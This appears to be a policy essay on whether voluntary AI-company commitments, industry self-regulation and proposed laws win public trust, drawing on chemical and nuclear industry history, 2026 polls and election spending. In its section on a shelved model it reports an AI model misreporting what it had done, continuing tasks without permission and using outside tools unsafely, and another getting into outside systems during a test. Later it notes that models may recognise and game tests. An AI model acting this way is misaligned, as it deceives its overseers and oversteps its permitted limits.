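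If the companies prevent only 5 units instead of the 30 they promised, people have given up a ban worth 20 and gained nothing. The experiment seems to have asked people to imagine companies that did what they said. In practice, people have to work out whether companies have kept their word, and they can't do that for most promises about AI.

### What happens when someone calls the promise empty

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019 about either plastic packaging or imported cars. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as supermarkets' promise to cut plastic packaging by the equivalent of almost 5% of household plastic waste. The rest read the same text, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the firms of exaggerating.

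People who read the accusation rated the firms' measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. But they were no more likely to want a law that would drastically cut disposable products or petrol cars. Their support for a milder law, which would make firms report publicly on their progress, was 0.16 points higher than that of people who had read only the firms' claims, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

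The firms' claims had therefore barely lowered support for law to begin with, unlike in Malhotra's experiments. One likely reason is that Kolcava's respondents read real companies' praise of themselves, whereas Malhotra's were told that every company had taken a definite step. Kolcava also thinks many Swiss people already had firm views on plastic waste that a short text couldn't change.

The averages combine different responses from the left and the right. On the left, the firms' claims reduced support for law, and the accusation only restored it to roughly its starting level. On the right, where support was lower to begin with, the accusation tended to raise it. A company whose promise proves empty can therefore expect people to stop believing it, but not an immediate surge in demand for law.

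Voluntary action can even increase support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of practices such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. A company's announcement of such a practice can make people more willing to require it by law, depending on their politics. Malhotra's result probably differs because he asked about rules much stricter than what companies had done, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require every company to do the same. An AI company that publishes its safety tests might therefore weaken support for a ban on powerful models while strengthening support for a law that makes its competitors publish theirs.

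### Responsible Care

Whether people should accept promises in place of law depends on whether companies keep them. The best-studied case is the American chemical industry. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. The chemical industry was clearly one of them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies also damaged the reputations of careful ones.

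In October 1989 the chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but decided for themselves by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

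King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories above a certain size must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

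Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than other companies, and in two of the four main analyses they improved more slowly. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the programme, while members continued at about their earlier rate. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mostly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

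The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The data also leave out accidents, which the programme tried to prevent as well.

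Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, gives three reasons why voluntary schemes struggle: bad companies join to deflect criticism, members stop trying once they're in, and other companies share the benefits without joining. Suppose ten companies share a reputation. Behaving carefully costs each company $10 million a year and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $3 million to each of the ten. If all ten are careful, each comes out $20 million ahead. But a company that quietly stops being careful saves $10 million and loses only $3 million.

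To prevent this, a company must expect to lose more than $7 million if it cheats. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to be above $28 million. If nobody inspects, no penalty is large enough. Responsible Care had neither outside inspectors nor penalties in the 1990s, and relied on embarrassing laggards in front of other chief executives.

In *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Cunningham (1994) had already identified these collective problems and argued for a different way of regulating the industry. By 2002 the American association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

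### Inspectors from other nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry did better. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book about INPO that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

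INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered it to shut. Nuclear companies also had less reason to cheat. There were few of them, and because the government regulated their business, a company that spent heavily on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival.

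Rees's evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's in one respect. It can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and there was no group of American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. Still, it's hard to see how peer inspection alone could have closed a plant against its owner's wishes.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies' voluntary schemes |
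|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Mostly the companies themselves |
| What a company risks by cheating | Embarrassment | A report to a regulator that can close the plant | Its reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Strong |

The AI column follows the description in *Beyond Training*, which counts an arrangement as self-regulation only if no independent body certifies what companies report. AI companies could set up such a body and pay accredited laboratories to check their reports. The companies are also few enough to watch each other, as the nuclear companies were. But they compete much harder than the nuclear companies did, and competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another, which is partly why Responsible Care was so lenient.

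A voluntary scheme also tends to weaken the threat that makes it work. Companies behave well partly to avoid a law, but if their behaviour satisfies the public, as it did in Malhotra's experiments, politicians have less reason to pass one and companies have less reason to go on behaving well. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* analyses a related problem with an economic model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. INPO did not weaken the threat of regulation, because the commission already had its powers and kept them however well the industry behaved. Peer inspection of AI companies could work the same way if a regulator already had the power to stop a release, but it would then supplement the law rather than replace it.

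### What Americans say about AI companies' own rules

Americans overwhelmingly say that AI safety measures should be compulsory. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. government over the safety of a new model.

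| What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems (Verasight) | 89% support |
| Requiring independent review of those systems (Verasight) | 89% support |
| Letting the government block the release of a system found to pose a risk (Verasight) | 81% support |
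| Who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety (Verasight) | 49% government, 15% AI companies |
| Whom they trust more to judge the safety of AI models (Verasight) | 30% government, 14% Anthropic |

The Quinnipiac poll also tests the supposed paradox better than most polls do, because it asked the same people about trust. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if everyone who opposed the standards or gave no answer was among those who trusted the leaders, at least 10% of the public both trusted them and wanted the standards to be compulsory. That is at least two in five of those who trusted them.

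The 89% figures are probably inflated by people's tendency to agree with survey statements, since Verasight says that people "agreed" with these requirements. In the same survey, 69% backed a far more drastic law that would make AI companies hand half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 64% backed it when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the law's sponsor. Many respondents were evidently inclined to support any measure against AI companies. But they did distinguish between the proposals, since support for testing was about 20 points higher than support for taking stock and was almost the same among Democrats and Republicans.

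At least 19% of adults wanted the government to have the final say in a dispute but did not trust it more than Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. They may think an elected government should decide even when it knows less. More than half chose neither the government nor Anthropic as the better judge, perhaps because they would prefer independent experts, as most people in Gallup's survey did.

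Companies get little credit for proposing rules themselves. In Verasight's survey, 9% thought AI companies proposed regulation mainly to protect the public, and 43% thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes these proposals as regulations that the industry drafted. People would presumably be at least as suspicious if companies also enforced the rules.

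However, none of these questions offered strict voluntary standards with an outside auditor as an alternative. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards, but the other choice was a deregulatory approach. Gallup's survey came closer, and it found that shared industry rules were about as popular as government ones. That fits Malhotra's finding that people take a scheme seriously when the whole industry joins.

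Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the general preference for government over firms as rule-maker depends on the setting. People favoured government for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. The researchers suggest that people accept firms' authority more readily at work because firms are the main users of AI there. But some respondents may have pictured binding rules that firms had helped to write, so even this result isn't clear support for voluntary rules.

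### How long a voluntary scheme holds off a law

The experiments can't show how long the effect lasts, because Malhotra and Kolcava measured opinions straight after people read about the companies. The history of JUUL, Malhotra's own example, is more useful. JUUL restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity vaping flavours in 2018, and Malhotra wrote in April 2019 that it was trying to head off stricter rules. Teenage vaping kept rising, and in January 2020 the FDA said it would act against any company selling cartridges in fruit or mint flavours.

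Outside verification didn't protect the chemical industry from regulation either. Four years after the industry made its security programme compulsory for members, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power over security at high-risk chemical plants. The attacks of September 2001 had made people ask what would happen if terrorists blew up a plant, and the industry's programme didn't cover companies that weren't members.

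American film ratings have lasted much longer. The film industry has run them since 1968 through a board that King and Lenox describe as wholly independent, and Congress has never replaced them. Free speech law leaves it little room to do so. Parents can also check a rating by watching the film, which keeps the industry close to what they expect, whereas nobody can check an AI company's safety tests by using its chatbot.

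A voluntary scheme can lower demand for a strict law, especially if every company joins, but probably only until something goes visibly wrong. There's little sign that AI companies' commitments have lowered demand even temporarily. The companies made them at the White House in 2023, yet support for more AI regulation was still rising in Navigator Research's polls in 2026. Support might have risen further without the commitments, though few Americans probably know they exist.

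## What AI companies do to win acceptance, and what each view advises

AI companies seek acceptance in several ways besides making voluntary commitments. They sell useful products, publish test results, give outsiders a say in choosing directors, survey the public, ask for laws and pay for election campaigns. These efforts aim at different kinds of approval, and a company can win one kind and fail to win another.

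### Three kinds of legitimacy

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) divides legitimacy into pragmatic, moral and cognitive kinds. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy with people who benefit from it, moral legitimacy with people who think it acts rightly, and cognitive legitimacy with people who understand it and take it for granted, as most people do with a post office. Suchman thought pragmatic legitimacy was the easiest to win and cognitive legitimacy the hardest but the most lasting.

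AI companies have a good deal of pragmatic legitimacy, since about half of American adults use chatbots. They have little moral legitimacy, since only 15% trust them to make decisions about AI, according to Anthropic's Public Record survey. Their cognitive legitimacy is also incomplete. People in Brent Buchanan's focus groups took Netflix and satellite navigation for granted but found new data centres sinister.

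| What companies do | Legitimacy they could gain | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sell useful products | Pragmatic, and cognitive in time | Whether the product does the user's own task |
| Publish safety policies and test reports | Moral | What the company wrote, but seldom whether staff followed it |
| Pay for outside testing | Moral | The tester's findings, if the tester can publish them |
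| Limit investors' control | Moral | Who chooses the directors |
| Survey and consult the public | Moral | Whether any decision changed |
| Call for laws | Moral, and cognitive if the law lasts | Which bills the company backs or fights |
| Pay for election campaigns | None directly | Public filings, which can be incomplete |

Only the first of these efforts has clearly worked. The others mostly aim at moral legitimacy, which the public doubts most and outsiders can check least.

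### Safety policies and a shelved model

Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and other companies followed, including Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. In these policies, each company says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework", and the changelog lists nine versions, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but a company free to revise its promises can also weaken them, and few outsiders will compare the versions.

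Laws already influence what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company kept its older Preparedness Framework, which goes further than the law in places and, according to the new document, may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI can change the older framework whenever it chooses, but not the legal requirements.

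OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company's own safety tests can affect its decisions. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*Wall Street Journal*, 28 September) that the company had cancelled the release planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, quotes the company saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

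Cancelling a release is a more convincing sign of care than publishing a policy because it costs money, and a company that only wanted to look careful could find a cheaper way. OpenAI gave up a stronger product while its competitors kept selling theirs, although no law required it to.

Still, an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word for the results. Six weeks earlier, the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had got into outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. People who trust OpenAI will see both decisions as caution, while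 others will wonder how many other models behave the same way.

### Auditors, directors and surveys

The day after the Astra report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

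Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it after consulting the industry, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does have outside auditors, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s, but no federal agency backs them as one backs the nuclear industry's inspectors.

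Some companies have also limited their investors' power. In 2023 Anthropic announced a trust whose members own no shares in the company and would eventually choose most of its directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. OpenAI set a limit in 2019, when it capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In May 2025 Altman told senators he wanted to turn the profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, quotes him as saying this would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed while keeping to its mission. The new structure has no cap. A limit that a company can remove when it needs more money gives the public little protection,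 because that is when investors' interests are most likely to conflict with everyone else's.

Surveys and consultations give people a say only if a company acts on the answers. Anthropic has interviewed 81,000 users of its chatbot, Claude, and surveyed the public. In 2023 it also asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. People could compare that model with the ordinary one, whereas after most surveys nobody outside the company can tell whether the answers made any difference.

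### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of governments

OpenAI's public position has changed twice. In May 2023 its chief executive, Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Two years later he asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman notes that Altman mentioned AI safety dozens of times in 2023 but hardly at all in 2025, when the hearing was about competition with China.

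In September 2026 OpenAI asked for binding rules again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wants Congress to require common tests, independent assessment and reports of serious incidents from the few laboratories that build the most capable models. He wants states to keep passing laws until Congress acts, and he endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, teenagers' use of companion chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

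Lehane admits that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of these bills before, and says a recent jump in capabilities changed its mind. He doesn't repeat Altman's call for licences, so OpenAI's 2026 position is still milder than its 2023 one. A company that loses a licence can't sell at all, while one that fails an assessment may only have to explain itself.

Anthropic (2026) went further in a June proposal, asking governments to regulate companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

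Within six months of the law passing, each company would also have to hire an independent evaluator and give it access to the company's best models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review and state whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic worries that companies would seek out lenient evaluators, so it suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. A common fund could pay the evaluators. These measures address Susan Shapiro's complaint that auditors depend on the clients they are supposed to check.

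The power to stop a model is the least settled part. In one version, an agency could act if a company skipped required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale. It couldn't act on its own opinion of the risk, and might have to go to court first.

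This is closer to a car recall than to drug approval, because a company could release a model before any agency had judged it. In an essay the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stricter comparison, to airliners, which aviation authorities certify before they carry passengers. He wrote that AI models should likewise have to pass technical testing, and that the government should block or reverse their release if they fall short.

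The proposal's four dangers also exclude the most common fears in Anthropic's own survey, such as job losses, though Anthropic has published a separate plan on jobs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says states should keep control of matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Anthropic also wants companies that comply with the new rules to remain open to lawsuits, which fits the public's preference for legal liability.

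The same month, the federal government limited the use of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that the company said it disagreed with the decision. Anthropic can object to one decision and still want an agency that can block models, especially since its proposal would let companies challenge decisions in court. But many people will have noticed only that a company asked for oversight and then objected to it.

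### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light rules, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
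| Major backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores in New York's Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Public First's candidate lost even though it spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. Lasher was hardly more sympathetic than Bores to Leading the Future's cause.

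*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes how the super PACs changed tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the article's figures, reports that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, and 42% of the two networks' primary spending had gone to the Bores race. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

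Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Democrats did well across the country, so these candidates might have lost even without AI money, and the results don't show that voters punished them for that support.

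The widely quoted figures for technology money as a whole can't be used to judge AI companies' spending on its own. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the cryptocurrency industry's share of the spending at about $170 million, more than two-thirds of the total.

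Donors had begun to lose interest before the vote. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), citing internal messages, attributes his decision to pressure from employees. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

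Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, not the company's, but the effect was awkward for OpenAI. Lehane says OpenAI supported the RAISE Act, yet a network Brockman helped fund spent more than $8 million against one of the people who wrote it. People who hear both facts will probably judge OpenAI's position by the spending rather than by Lehane's statement.

### Whether companies that ask for regulation mean it

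Laws can solve a problem that a careful company can't solve alone. If one company delays a model for six months to test it, its competitors take the customers, and the public may be no safer. If a law makes every company wait, each loses much less. A chief executive who sincerely fears the technology therefore has a good reason to ask for rules that bind every company.

The details of Anthropic's proposal also support its sincerity. A company that wanted a regulator it could control would hardly propose assigning evaluators at random, remaining open to lawsuits, or leaving stronger state laws in force. The size thresholds exempt small firms, so the costs fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, whereas the cost of meat inspection rules fell most heavily on small packers. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* concludes that Amodei is earnest, while acknowledging that his company stands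 to benefit. As evidence of its own sincerity, OpenAI can cite GPT-6.1 Astra, a product it gave up for the sake of standards it now wants Congress to impose on everyone.

A sceptic would reply that large companies can easily afford such rules. Suppose that tests, evaluators and reports cost each covered company $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. Startups would pay nothing, so the law wouldn't stop new companies from forming, but they would face these costs just as they became large enough to compete. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and uses external reviewers, so a law requiring both would mainly impose new costs on other companies. Fudan University reads Amodei's essay partly as a message to investors that Anthropic benefits from having complied early.

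Asking for a modest law can also prevent a harsher one. Most of Verasight's respondents supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. If a modest law weakens support for a strict one, as modest voluntary steps did in Neil Malhotra's experiments, a company that feared losing its stock would be wise to campaign for a testing law even if it did not care about safety.

The timing fits this account too, at least for OpenAI. It asked for licences when Congress was worried about safety, for light rules when Congress was worried about China, and for binding rules two months before elections in which candidates of both parties were attacking data centres. Warnings about danger also serve as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very capable.

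Neither case can win outright, because a sincere company and a calculating one would often do the same things. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that it suits chief executives when the public discusses their characters instead of regulating their companies. Motive matters less if people can judge the law itself. The meat packers' real interests became clear in the 1906 argument over who would pay for inspection. AI companies' interests will become clear in arguments over amendments, such as who pays the evaluators, whether an agency can act without going to court first, and whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally. A company that keeps supporting a bill after losing on such points is probably sincere, or at least the public has nothing to fear from its motives.

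### How far food, drugs and cars are a guide

Amodei compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or used badly. He expects the comparison to become outdated. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he thinks the strongest systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which would call for tougher measures. The comparison already has four weaknesses.

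American trials of heart stents lasted a median of 28 months. An AI model tested for that long would be obsolete before it went on sale, since companies replace their best models several times a year. Repeated checks after release, as with cars, suit AI better. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also correct it overnight, as Waymo did with its taxis. But nobody can recall a model that anyone can download or that a thief has copied, so checks after release come too late for those models.

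AI can harm people who don't use it. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the same patients, but an AI regulator would have to weigh a programmer's faster work against the risk that a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers. Theories of consumer confidence can't settle this, because the person at risk isn't the consumer. Cars are a better comparison than drugs because they also kill pedestrians, but a single car can't harm thousands of people at once.

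**Tests.** A drug trial has an agreed measure of success, such as the number of patients who survive a year. Anthropic calls the evaluation of powerful models a young discipline and admits that there aren't yet enough mature independent evaluators. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. Volkswagen's cars behaved better during emissions tests too, but engineers had deliberately programmed them to. Testers should especially doubt good results from a model that deceives its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

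The earlier calculation suggests that imperfect AI tests could still be worth having. But their value depends on buyers knowing how weak the tests are, and official approval tends to hide their weaknesses.

**The regulator.** The FDA had been checking new drugs for more than twenty years before the thalidomide case established its reputation. An American AI agency would start with no record and little public confidence. Its approval might not reassure many people until it had blocked something dangerous and the public had seen that it was right. That isn't a reason to delay creating one, since the FDA also started without a reputation.

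The same body still shouldn't both promote and police an industry, as Britain's agriculture ministry did with food before the BSE crisis. At the White House in September, Trump praised the executives for the growth they would bring and promised to appoint the person who would oversee them. People therefore have some reason to doubt that the government would stop a dangerous model.

### What each view implies for companies

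On the view that people trust firms because rules constrain them, AI companies should want a strong regulator and help it earn a good reputation. They would support its budget and independence as well as the law that created it, and let outside experts publish results that embarrass them. They would stop paying to elect the politicians who will oversee them, because a regulator that seems controlled by the industry can't reassure people. They would expect little from the White House accord. Since Americans trust independent experts on AI more than the government, evaluators who report publicly may reassure people sooner than an agency would.

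If people like the products but object to the firms' power, companies should give up some of that power. They could accept liability for harm, give users real control over their data, or let a body they can't overrule decide how employers and police may use their models. Better chatbots and nonbinding surveys won't address the objection. A company that follows this view should also worry about a law limited to catastrophic risks. Such a law could help prevent a biological attack, which is worth a great deal, but it wouldn't protect a worker who fears losing her job.

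Companies that believe distrust drives the demand for rules should concentrate on deserving trust. Paolo Pinotti's work suggests that people distrust firms largely because of what firms do, so advertising is a poor substitute for better conduct. Volkswagen's cheating seems to have hurt other German carmakers too, so each AI company also has an interest in exposing careless competitors. But a company may spend years winning the public's trust and still face the law it hoped to avoid, since trust in firms didn't reduce support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's study.

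If poll answers mean little, companies can disregard large majorities for regulation, spend their money on politicians and fix only the complaints that move votes, such as electricity bills near data centres. Leading the Future's donors acted roughly this way. The elections gave this approach mixed support, because AI decided few votes, as sceptics of the polls would expect, but the campaign money also achieved little. The greater danger is complacency, because a scandal can turn a vague wish for safety into law within months, as happened after Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide. Companies that had dismissed the polls would then have no say, or no credibility, when politicians wrote the law.

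On the view that regulation serves the firms, a company that wants profit should ask for rules with high fixed costs and offer its own staff to help write and enforce them, which is how regulatory capture usually begins. A company that wants acceptance should instead support rules that cost it at least as much as they cost its competitors, and keep its lawyers out of the drafting. It should also stop expecting gratitude, since few Americans think AI companies propose rules mainly to protect the public.

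Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that requires independent tests of the most capable models. The views then differ on what should happen over the next few years:

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules create trust | Trust in AI companies rises, mainly among people who know of the law and trust the agency | Trust doesn't change even among those people |
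| People trust products, not power | People think no better of the companies' power, and still want rules on jobs and data | Calls for rules on jobs and data fade as the products improve |
| Distrust drives demand | People who come to trust the companies stop asking for more rules | They go on asking as much as before |
| Poll answers mean little | Most people still say they want more regulation, and few know that a law has passed | Support for more regulation falls among people who know of the law |
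| Regulation serves the firms | Few companies grow past the size threshold, and failures are as common as before | Failures become rarer while smaller competitors keep growing |

Researchers can study how regulation affects trust without waiting for Congress, because California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on the most capable models and most states haven't. Anthropic's first survey ended in December 2025, before those laws took effect, and the company plans to repeat it. With nearly 2,000 respondents in the largest states, a second survey should detect a change of about three points in trust in California compared with the rest of the country. It would also have to ask whether people had heard of the law, because a law can hardly reassure people who don't know about it, and most people in the Melbourne survey knew of no AI rules in their own country.
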